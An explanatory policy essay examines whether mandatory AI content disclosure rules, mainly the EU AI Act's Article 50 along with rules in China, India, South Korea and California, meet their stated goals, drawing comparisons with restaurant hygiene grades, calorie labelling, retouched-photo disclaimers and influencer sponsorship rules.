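# Do mandatory AI content disclosure rules achieve their goals?

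## What AI disclosure rules require and what they are for

AI content disclosure rules are laws that require companies, and sometimes individuals, to reveal that artificial intelligence made or altered text, images, recordings or videos. Some require a notice that people can see or hear, while others require a signal that only software can read. The European Union and China require both.

AI disclosure rules are new. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) codes 409 laws and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025. Rules on labels, watermarks and identity checks made up about 4% of the binding ones, and governments adopted almost all of these after 2023. Among older approaches, about 45% of binding instruments punish people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content, and about 25% let an official body decide whether a claim is true. In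 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down provisions for an official fact-checking unit in India. Disclosure rules avoid that legal problem because a regulator can enforce them without ruling on whether the content is accurate.

The main mandates and their dates are:

- European Union: Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.
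- China: the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and bind platforms as well as generators.
- India: the IT ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, to require labels and provenance records, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
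- South Korea: the AI Basic Act, which Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, class as a comprehensive AI statute, took effect on 22 January 2026. It includes a duty to label generative AI output, though the government promised at least a year without fines.
- California: the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so states supply many of the binding rules. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) dates from 2024 and covers large generators. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

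### One image, from generator to phone

Suppose the owner of a local news page that earns money from advertising uses a commercial image generator to make a photograph of the town's bridge after a collapse that never happened. The AI Act calls the company that offers the generator the provider and the page's owner the deployer. It classes the picture as a deepfake because it resembles a real object and would falsely appear authentic.

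Before the owner downloads the picture, the provider adds two machine-readable marks. The first is provenance metadata, a record attached to the file of how the picture was made. The provider signs this record cryptographically so that software can detect later tampering. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and apps show the record to users as Content Credentials. The second mark is a watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, which is a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but matching software can detect. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, calls for both marks on images because no single technique yet meets all the law's requirements. A provider may also keep a fingerprint of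 the picture, a compact description in a database that software can match to later copies, but under the code a fingerprint alone is not enough.

Viewers can't see the provider's hidden mark, so the page's owner, as the deployer, must add a visible label, such as an icon or the words "AI-generated". The European Commission states that deployers cannot rely on the hidden mark to meet this duty.

The owner then posts the picture. The platform makes its own compressed copy, which may lose the metadata. If the platform's software reads the metadata first, the platform can add a label beside the post. A viewer takes a screenshot that crops out the label and sends it to a friend. The screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, but a good watermark should still be in the pixels.

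The friend has doubts and uploads the screenshot to a detector. Some detectors look for a mark, but each generally works with only one marking technique, so a detector for one company's watermark may find nothing in another company's image. Other detectors need no mark and look for traces that AI generation leaves in the content. The EU code's drafters did not consider these mature enough to satisfy the law. A negative result from either kind is weak evidence that the bridge fell, because the image may come from a generator that adds no mark or from someone using ordinary photo-editing software. A detector can also wrongly flag a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

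### The goals

Legislators give several reasons for these rules and tend not to distinguish between them. A single paragraph of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists aims including less fraud and manipulation, protection for democratic processes, informed decisions, personal autonomy and trust in the "information ecosystem". Separating five goals is useful because different evidence is relevant to each.

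The most modest justification for disclosure rules is that people have a right to know when a machine made what they are looking at, whatever they then do about it. The visible label in China's mandatory technical standard has much the same purpose. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the label is meant to notify the public.

Reducing deception is a more ambitious goal, because a label has to change what people believe. The AI Act's recital on marking states the concern about deception most clearly.

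*Recital 133* of the AI Act lists misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as the risks that justify marking AI-generated content. India's junior IT minister gave a similar reason on the government's behalf, telling parliament that labels and traceable metadata let users identify synthetic material and "prevent deception or misuse", according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

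A third goal is to slow the spread of harmful fakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Yu Yonghe, a senior official at China's internet regulator, wrote in February 2026 that labelling had narrowed the space for false information. The translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) contains counts of labelled items but no measurement of how far false content spread before and after labelling. Abbas and colleagues think a label may prompt people to check content before sharing it, but that disclosure may not directly reduce the spread of misinformation.

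The fourth goal is traceability, the ability to work out where a file came from. Yu describes the Chinese system as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where. India requires platforms to embed permanent metadata or identifiers for this purpose where technically feasible, according to ANI's *Government makes it mandatory to label AI generated content to counter deepfake* (2026).

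The fifth purpose is to help platforms recognise AI-generated content automatically. Recital 136 of the AI Act links marking to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation. Platforms can do this more easily if they can detect AI-generated content without manual review.

Whether disclosure rules work depends on which of these goals is meant, because a rule can meet one and miss another. If a hobbyist makes the bridge picture and posts it on social media, EU law requires no visible label, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The provider must still mark the file, so platforms and investigators can recognise the picture, but neighbours scrolling past it get no notice. If someone types a caption under the picture instead, readers know from it that AI made the picture, but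 an investigator can't learn which generator was used. Even a properly labelled picture can reach millions of people, so a label can satisfy the right to know without reducing the spread.

### From rule to outcome

For a label to change what a viewer does, six things have to happen in order. The maker has to comply, the mark has to survive, the platform has to show a label, and the viewer has to notice it, understand it and act differently. If p₁ is the share of items whose makers comply, and each later p is the share that passes a step among those that passed the one before, the share of items for which the rule changes anything is

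p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

For illustration, if every step succeeded 80% of the time, the overall success rate would be about 26%. At 90%, it would be about 53%. The overall rate also can't exceed the rate of the weakest step. If makers mark only 30% of the relevant content, a better label design can't raise the total above 30%.

Compliance should be easiest to get from large, identifiable companies. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories of its code by 18 November, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is a promise, so the list is weak evidence of coverage, the share of content requiring a label that carries one. Companies do have their own reasons to mark output. For example, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) mentions that models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated material, so developers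 benefit from being able to filter it out. Fraudsters, who are behind several of the risks in Recital 133, have no such reason to mark theirs.

Whether a marking survives depends on the medium. An image can carry both metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it can only be watermarked. The EU code does not require a watermark for text under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because short passages often contain too little text for a reliable pattern.

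The third step, in which the platform reads the hidden mark and shows a visible label, is needed only if the picture doesn't already have one. If a deployer has put a label in the picture itself, the platform only has to leave it there. China requires platforms to check metadata and add a notice. The AI Act does not require this of platforms that only host other people's content, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. Without the platform's help, viewers have to suspect a picture first and then find a detector. The Commission's guidelines allow for this by treating "first exposure" to a hidden mark as the moment when a person who wants to verify the content opens the detection tool.

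Getting people to notice a disclosure and getting them to understand it are goals that conflict to some extent. A large, frequent notice is hard to miss at first, but people may learn to ignore it. The Commission warned of this habituation in its draft guidance on telling people that they are talking to an AI system, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. A discreet notice is less annoying but easier to misread. For example, China permits an audio label that spells "AI" in Morse code, which listeners won't understand if they have never been told about it.

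Viewers may take even a plain "AI-generated" label to mean "false". The European Commission states in its code that the label concerns a work's artificial origin and is not meant to indicate its trustworthiness. Content Credentials have the same limit. They can verify which tool produced a file and whether anyone has modified it since, but not whether it is true, as Abbas and colleagues point out.

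What counts as acting differently depends on the goal. If the goal is to protect the right to know, the sixth step is unnecessary, because a viewer who understands the label but does nothing differently has still received the information the rule is meant to provide. If the goal is to reduce the spread of content, the viewer must choose not to share it. If the goal is to reduce deception, the change is harder to define. If a label makes people doubt the fake bridge and an accurate AI-written flood warning by the same amount, they believe less overall but are no better at telling true from false.

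### When no viewer has to react

Moderation and traceability require only the first three conditions. To limit the spread of the bridge picture, a platform needs the provider to have marked it, the mark to have survived, and its own software to read the mark. It does not have to show anyone a label. At the same invented success rate of 80% per step, all three steps succeed about 51% of the time, compared with 26% for all six. This is a reason to expect machine-readable marks to help moderation more than visible labels change minds, provided that platforms look for the marks.

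Different conditions apply when an automated system, rather than a viewer, reads the mark. Errors matter more, because the system can act on a false positive across a whole platform before anyone has looked at the image. A mark also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the content is illegal. In Recital 136, the EU's legislators specify that a label should not influence that decision, so the platform still has to judge the image on other grounds.

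Tracing a file to its source depends on what the mark records as well as whether it survives. The EU code requires metadata to record that AI made or altered the content. It only encourages providers to add the system's name, the company's name and the time of generation, although the cryptographic signature can help to verify the provider. China's Measures require the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Neither set of fields names the person who typed the prompt. To identify that person, an investigator would need the provider's records. China's Measures require providers to keep logs for at least six months when a user asks for a file without a visible label. To keep costs down, China's regulator requires the metadata to retain only the last platform that carried the file, so the record does not show the whole route from the generator to the phone.

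## Older disclosure mandates: restaurant grades, calorie counts, retouched photos and sponsored posts

Four older disclosure rules are useful comparisons for AI labels because researchers have had time to measure their results. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window. The United States and England make large restaurant chains put calorie counts on their menus. Israel, France and Norway require a notice on advertisements in which someone has digitally reshaped a model's body. European consumer law requires social media influencers to make clear when a post is advertising.

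A restaurant grade posted in a window has no metadata to lose, so these cases are weak evidence on whether marks on AI content survive. They are better evidence on the steps that depend on people, from compliance with the rule to a change in the audience's behaviour.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast three evenings of hidden-camera footage from dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. Under the new rule a score of 90 or more earned an A, and the restaurant had to display the card in its window. Cities within the county could decide whether to require posting, and most required it within a year.

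In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the economists Jin and Leslie used this sudden change to study how firms respond when customers learn more about them. They combined the county's inspection records with restaurants' quarterly revenue from tax data and with hospital admissions across California. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

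Restaurant scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner, and Jin and Leslie found signs that this had happened. Before 1998 the distribution of scores was smooth, but after the grade cards arrived it had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. They thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Inspectors have no such influence over hospital admissions, so the fall in admissions suggested that some of the improvement was real.

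After the study came out in 2003, nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. In 61% of the adoption debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result for three years while working on food safety, and doubted it only when planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than admissions. The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the south of the state in the years just before grade cards were introduced. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appears to have been the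 main cause, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination.

Salmonella rates were falling across Southern California at the time, in counties with and without grade cards. Between 1994 and 1999, the rate dropped from 25.2 to 11.8 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced the cards, the rate fell by 41% in Orange County and by 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original study's method to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998, they found an "effect" about as large as the one reported for Los Angeles.

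They also found a flaw in the statistics. The study's design calls for a comparison known as a triple difference. Write F for the change in foodborne admissions after January 1998 and D for the change in admissions for other digestive illnesses, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The effect of the cards is then

(F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere).

The changes below are relative to the rest of Southern California and are in log units, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

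| Hospital admissions, 1995–1999 | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive illness | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect of the cards is 0.02, which is practically zero. The original regression, however, applied a single blended trend of −0.05 to both kinds of illness in the comparison region, although it fitted neither. On the same data, that regression gives −0.28, an apparent fall of about 24%.

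The choice of comparison region still matters. The corrected method shows a smaller but statistically significant fall when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of California using the original list of diseases. That fall shrinks and loses significance once the list includes campylobacter, one of the two most common causes of bacterial food poisoning. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the decline in Los Angeles is pronounced relative to central and northern California but insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the egg outbreak is the simpler explanation, because the spillover would have to have been as strong in counties without cards as the effect in Los Angeles, and salmonella was already falling in both Los Angeles and Orange County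 by 1996.

Later evidence on health is suggestive at best. In New York City, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after letter grading began, according to *Restaurant inspection letter grades and salmonella infections, New York, New York, USA*. This too is a before-and-after comparison between regions, so a local outbreak or a change in food supply could have skewed the result.

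Grades also lose value when inspectors are lenient or inconsistent. Customers learn little from an A if almost every restaurant has one. In *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier article on grading systems, Ho found uniform grade inflation in San Diego and unreliable scores in New York.

The findings on scores and revenue are more credible, since Ho and colleagues did not dispute them. More recent work also indicates that customers respond to hygiene scores. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to show the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. An explicit alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

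### Calorie counts

Menus are easier to study than window cards because researchers can hand different menus to different tables. Since May 2018, a US federal rule has required chains with 20 or more locations to post calorie counts. The reasoning is that people underestimate the calories in restaurant food, so accurate figures should lead them to order less.

Cawley, Susskind and Willage (2018), in *The Impact of Information Disclosure on Consumer Behavior*, tested calorie counts at two full-service restaurants on a university campus. A smartphone app randomly assigned each party to either the usual menus or identical ones with calorie counts. Among 5,551 diners, the counts reduced the calories ordered by 45 per person, or 3.0%. The reduction came from starters and main courses, with no detectable change in drinks or desserts. The estimate depends somewhat on adjusting for factors such as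 the diner's age, the table and the server. The raw averages were 1,462 calories with the counts and 1,488 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A related experiment asked diners after the meal how many calories they had ordered. *Does Information Disclosure Improve Consumer Knowledge?* reports that calorie counts on the menu made these estimates 4.0% more accurate and reduced by 28.9% the chance that a diner would underestimate the meal by half or more. Diners whose menus had listed the exact figures an hour or so earlier were still wrong by 34.2% on average, and many had not noticed the figures, added them up or remembered them.

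The most recent systematic review points to an even smaller change in what people order. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* (2025) combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants and estimated with high confidence that, with labelling, people who would otherwise choose a 600-calorie meal choose one with 11 fewer calories (1.8%). It estimated a larger reduction of 35 calories in what people eat, but with low confidence, because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories.

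The review's main searches stopped in August 2021, before England introduced its rule. Since April 2022, food businesses in England with 250 or more employees have had to show calories wherever customers choose their food. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people to examine whether the country bought fewer calories as a result. The comparison group was purchases from smaller outlets in Scotland and Wales, because the big chains had added calorie counts there too.

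The English study found no evidence of a change in the calories people bought. The estimated immediate effect was 96 fewer calories per person per week, with a margin of error from 471 fewer to 280 more. People in England were buying about 2,350 calories a week from these outlets. If the 1.8% reduction from the Cochrane review applied to all of them, people would buy about 42 fewer calories a week, a difference far too small for this study to detect. The English data are therefore compatible with either a small benefit or none.

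One reason to expect little effect from calorie labels is that most customers don't notice them. *Calorie labelling regulations in England* (Kalbus and Rinaldi, 2025) cites survey results from late 2022 in which only 26% of customers in England noticed the labels and 14% used them to choose.

### Retouched photographs

Laws on retouched photographs are the closest precedent for AI labels, because they too require a notice about how an image was made. Israel passed its law in 2012, France in 2017 and Norway in 2021, according to an article in The Conversation. The Israeli law requires the notice to cover at least 7% of the advertisement. The French law requires the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) to be legible but sets no size or position. Legislators hoped that viewers would stop comparing their own bodies with ones they knew were not real.

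Experiments give that hope little support. Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills, psychologists at York University in Canada, reviewed 15 of them and concluded that disclaimers did not make women less dissatisfied with their bodies after seeing images of very thin models. Mills's explanation, in York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019), is that a picture immediately affects how a woman thinks her body should look, and learning that the picture is unreal does not undo this. Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, according to *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a meta-analysis of the same literature.

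Poor visibility does not seem to be the reason. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women as they looked at fashion advertisements. Women shown a labelled advertisement looked at the label for significantly longer than other women looked at the same spot on an unlabelled one. There was also weak evidence that reading a label that named the altered body part drew women's eyes to that part, but the total time spent looking at each body area did not differ between the groups.

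Perhaps viewers notice the label on a retouched photo but don't know enough about retouching for it to mean much. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia tested this with 363 female students, some of whom read a story about photo manipulation before seeing labelled advertisements. Marist Poll's *Do Photoshop Disclaimers Work?* says the study may disappoint supporters of disclaimers.

These experiments measure how women feel shortly after seeing a few advertisements, so they could not detect slower effects, such as advertisers retouching less because they dislike the label. For short-term effects, they are good evidence that people can see and understand a notice about an image's origin without it changing how the image affects them.

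How far this carries over to AI depends on the harm. In the bridge example, a label could plausibly help because viewers only have to accept that the bridge is still standing. But viewers of a humiliating fake video may think less of the person in it even when they know it is fake, and an "AI-generated" label does nothing to prevent that. A legible notice on a retouched photograph does at least serve viewers' right to know it was altered.

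### Sponsored posts

Many influencers don't disclose sponsored posts at all. The European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland screened influencers' posts and announced in February 2024 that influencers "rarely disclose commercial content", according to Europalov's *Undersøkelse av påvirkeres markedsføring på sosiale medier* (2024), a Norwegian summary of the announcement.

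Guidance does not seem to have solved the problem. Norway's consumer regulator published advice on labelling social media advertising in 2022 and updated it in 2025. In April 2026 the country's Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2026), sent the regulator examples of missing labels, unclear labels and posts in which readers could hardly tell who the advertiser was. It considered several of these practices widespread. The examples can't establish how common the problem is, but they show that it persisted four years after the guidance was first published.

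Enforcement has been light where figures exist. Ireland's consumer protection commission named only two influencers as having received compliance notices in a year, according to The Irish Times' *Influencers face the not so glamorous reality of regulation* (2025), although the advertising industry's own watchdog ruled against many more. The commission said it had further investigations under way.

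Compliance is poor because a paid post is worth more to the advertiser if it looks like a sincere recommendation, and because a regulator can't tell from the post alone whether money changed hands. In Los Angeles, by contrast, an inspector decides a restaurant's grade, and anyone passing can see if the card is missing from the window. AI disclosure rules have the same difficulty as sponsorship rules wherever they depend on people labelling their own material, since an AI-generated photograph without a label looks like any other photograph.

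Compliance checks of this kind count missing labels. They don't show what the law achieved, because they include no comparable group of influencers who weren't required to disclose. Disclosure could have been even rarer without the rules.

### Overload, evasion and box-ticking

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against mandated disclosure in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They called such disclosure a "spectacular failure", a phrase Ho and colleagues quote. They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the state little, bans nothing and offends few people, so they require it even when they have no evidence that it will help. For it to work, lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must supply it clearly, and people must read it, understand it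 and use it well. But most people don't have the time or desire to study every decision, and are often sensible not to. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers usually require more disclosure, which makes people less likely to pay attention to the next one.

That last problem, overload, occurs when people receive more information than they are willing or able to use, either because one notice is too long or because there are too many notices. Most people, for example, accept online terms and conditions without opening them. Calorie menus are a milder case. A diner who orders a starter, a main course and a drink, and shares a dessert, has to find four figures, halve one and add them up. Overload may be part of the reason diners' estimates were still off by a third, although lack of interest would produce the same result.

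Evasion means avoiding the disclosure or keeping it from reaching the audience. The clearest example is an influencer who leaves the word "advertisement" out of a sponsored post.

Box-ticking means producing the disclosure in some form without getting it to people when they need it. Calorie labels at English restaurant chains are an example. Huse and Kalbus (2026), in *Compliance With England's Calorie Labeling Regulations 3 Years After Policy Implementation*, visited the websites of 77 chains and found calorie labels on all of them, so a regulator who checked only whether chains publish calorie counts would have recorded 100% compliance. But only 52% showed the labels on the menu customers see first. At 21 chains customers had to click on each dish, and at 12 they had to download a separate file. Only 40% printed the calories as prominently as the dish's name, price or description, and only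 20% met every requirement the researchers checked. The researchers could not tell whether the chains had fallen short on purpose or had misread the rules.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They accept that many disclosure policies fail, but argue that disclosure works when it fits how consumers and businesses already make decisions. People see a hygiene grade while choosing where to eat, and can use it without effort. Restaurant owners already track their takings, so they will notice if a B drives customers away, and they know how to improve their hygiene. Fung, Graham and Weil call this approach "targeted transparency", and their model case was Los Angeles's restaurant grades.

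Restaurant grading is now a weaker model case than it was in 2007. According to Ho and colleagues, the book's account of grading rested entirely on the Los Angeles evidence, and the health benefit was the most striking part of that evidence. The Transparency Policy Project, which continues the three authors' work, cites the fall in hospital admissions alongside Ho's earlier criticisms of grade inflation and inconsistent scoring. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification" but later questioned the 20% figure.

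Still, Fung, Graham and Weil describe a mechanism, and the evidence that bears on it most directly, the revenue and the inspection scores, has held up. The two camps disagree less about whether disclosure can work than about how often the right conditions occur. Calorie counts suggest that the conditions are hard to meet. They appear on the menu at the moment of choice, which is close to what advocates of targeted transparency recommend, yet they shift orders by only about 2%. Labels on retouched photographs meet the conditions much less well, because a woman leafing through a magazine isn't making a decision that the label could inform. Someone scrolling past an AI-generated image usually isn't either, at least until they consider sharing it.

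### When the discloser changes instead of the reader

Under both accounts, disclosure could still help without most readers acting on it, because a company that has to publish an unflattering fact may change its product or conduct. Kalbus and Rinaldi argue that this may be the more promising way for calorie labels to work, because it requires so little effort from customers. A diner who never looks at the numbers will still eat fewer calories if the restaurant has replaced its heaviest burger with a lighter one.

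There is some evidence that England's calorie labelling law led restaurants to sell lower-calorie items. Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, compared the menus of 78 chains in September 2021, seven months before the law took effect, with their menus a year later. The average item had 9 fewer calories, a fall of 2%. Burgers fell by 103 calories and soft drinks and other beverages by 36. The average fell because the chains replaced items. Those they dropped averaged 458 calories and the new ones 434, while the calories in items that stayed on the menu hardly changed.

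The 9-calorie estimate is uncertain. Essman and colleagues had no comparison group, so other pressures on menus in 2022, such as rising food prices, could account for some of the change. They also had no sales figures, so a rarely ordered salad counted as much as a bestseller. Items at Western-style fast-food and takeaway chains went up by 42 calories on average. But the overall decrease agrees with earlier research, mostly American, which they summarise as a reduction of about 15 calories per menu item. In *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content*, a study of workplace cafeterias, Kalbus and Rinaldi found that the calories people bought did not change in response to the law, although the average calorie content of the food on offer fell over time.

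Restaurant hygiene disclosure works similarly, except that customers respond to it. A B grade reduces revenue, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen, and the San Francisco restaurants that received an alert on Yelp were less likely to receive another. But businesses don't necessarily have to lose customers before they change. The English chains changed their menus when only 14% of customers were using the calorie labels. They may have expected a stronger reaction, or wanted to avoid the embarrassment of printing a very high calorie count.

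AI labels could influence publishers in the same way. Suppose a hotel advertises with an AI-generated picture of a sea view that it doesn't have. If the hotel has to print "AI-generated" across the picture, the picture loses much of its value, and the hotel may use a real photograph instead. The labeling rule would then have prevented a deception without any guest reading a label.

But AI labels lack two features that helped in restaurants: they don't come in degrees, and they don't reward improvement. A chain can lower a calorie count gradually, while the label "AI-generated" is all or nothing. An accurate AI-made flood map and the fake bridge collapse get the same label, so a publisher can't earn a better one by being more truthful. The only ways to escape the label are to use less AI, to stay just below the amount of AI editing that triggers the duty, or to say nothing. The spike at 90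 in Los Angeles shows how strongly a threshold can attract people who stand to gain from it. Legislators have not given reduced AI use as a goal of these rules, and it could be a loss if publishers gave up harmless uses, such as the flood map, to avoid looking untrustworthy.

Visible AI labels also lack an outside check. They depend largely on publishers declaring their own use of AI, as influencers must declare their own payments. By contrast, a county inspector awards the hygiene grade, and although English chains publish their own calorie figures, they are large companies whose menus anyone can inspect. Machine-readable marks provide more of a check, because they don't depend on the honesty of the person who posts the picture. A booking site could find the mark in the hotel's picture and ask why there is no label. But if the mark is gone, or the hotel chose a generator that adds none,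 the hotel can leave the label off at little risk.

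## The EU AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 of the AI Act divides four duties between the companies that provide AI systems and the publishers and others who use them.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it, and offer a way to detect the mark | Providers of generators | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
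| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The third duty concerns systems that observe people, such as a camera that guesses museum visitors' ages, and does not involve labelling content.

The later date for existing generators comes from an amending law, the AI Omnibus. According to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), a paper on how providers could prove compliance, EU legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than a month before the marking duty would have applied to everyone. The extra time ran out on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Neither date is retroactive, so nobody has to label a deepfake made before 2 August 2026. For text, the date of publication counts,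 so an article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published unreviewed in September needs a label (Reed Smith, a law firm, 2026).

Article 50 is short, and most of the detail about its scope comes from non-binding guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Under the guidelines, the article has a wide geographical reach. For example, a company on another continent that posts a deepfake on the open internet has to label it, because the company can foresee that people in the EU will watch it.

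### Telling people they are talking to a machine

A provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the exchange begins. The European Commission sets four conditions for this duty: the software must be an AI system, its maker must intend it for two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be human. The duty doesn't cover a traditional out-of-office email, which isn't an AI system, or a spam filter, which isn't intended for two-way exchange. If a customer service worker has AI draft a reply, then checks and sends it, the customer's exchange with the AI isn't direct, so the customer doesn't have to be told about the AI.

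Providers can leave the notice out if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt, and a provider cannot use the exception if vulnerable people, such as young children, may use the system without realising it is AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, while a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an AI agent working undercover. This second exception applies in some form to all four duties.

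Like chatbots, AI agents that book tables or negotiate contracts must disclose that they are AI. They must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will encounter a human, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such an encounter is reasonably likely.

The Commission has ruled out several notices that would inform hardly anyone: a line in the terms and conditions, a general statement that "services on this website use AI", and a vague reference to an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but AI companions and chatbots that give financial or health advice are likely to need reminders.

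This is the easiest of the duties to meet and to check. The provider controls the screen where the notice appears, the notice doesn't have to survive a download or a screenshot, and an inspector can check for it by opening the chatbot.

### Marking "as far as technically feasible"

Providers of generators have to mark their output and also make the mark detectable. In the European Commission's reading, a watermark without an available detector does not comply. The law sets four requirements for marks and detectors taken together:

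- Effective: people can use them to tell the provider's output from other content.
- Reliable: they are accurate under normal conditions.
- Robust: they stay accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: they work across different companies' systems and marking techniques.

All four apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter that depends on the available technology, not on the skill of a provider's own engineers. Providers don't have to use a technique that nobody has yet brought to market. Cost is considered separately. The "state of the art" means what the field accepts as good practice, which may be well behind the latest research.

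These qualifications make the duty realistic, since no known watermark survives every alteration. They also tie the legal standard to current industry practice. Providers must upgrade their marks as good practice improves, but if the whole industry settled for a weak mark on some type of content, a regulator would find it hard to demand a strong one.

### What providers don't have to mark

The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. Spellchecking, noise reduction and removing red-eye from a photograph need no mark. Summarising a text, replacing a face and generating speech in a real person's voice do need one. The guidelines also require a mark when AI alters the shape of someone's body. This covers some of the same pictures as the French and Israeli laws on retouched photographs, although only software will detect the EU mark.

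The European Commission counts AI translation among the exempt edits. If a propaganda site has AI translate a human-written article into twenty languages, none of the translations needs a mark. Translation could also remove the mark from text that had one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites published tests showing that translation makes text watermarks much harder to detect. Someone could therefore generate a watermarked article in one language, then translate it with a second system that has no duty to add a new watermark. The exemption makes sense for the many people who use AI to translate their own honest writing, but it is probably the largest gap in the marking of text.

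The guidelines also exempt source code, including its comments, because marking is meant to protect people from deception, and code is there for computers to run. They exclude messages that pass only between machines for the same reason.

Very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and button labels, also fall outside the duty, but they could rarely deceive anyone on their own. The code of practice's 200-token threshold for watermarks matters more because 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words, enough for most social media posts and for a fraudulent text message.

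The remaining exclusions mostly cover content that stays inside a company. A film studio doesn't have to mark intermediate versions, only the final output. A manufacturer can skip the mark on technical drawings if only a fixed group of its own staff and the provider's will see them and it has safeguards against leaks. Unrecorded live content in a video game may also go unmarked if marking isn't feasible and players know it is AI-generated. These exclusions exempt little content that could mislead the public, provided the content stays internal.

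### The deepfake test

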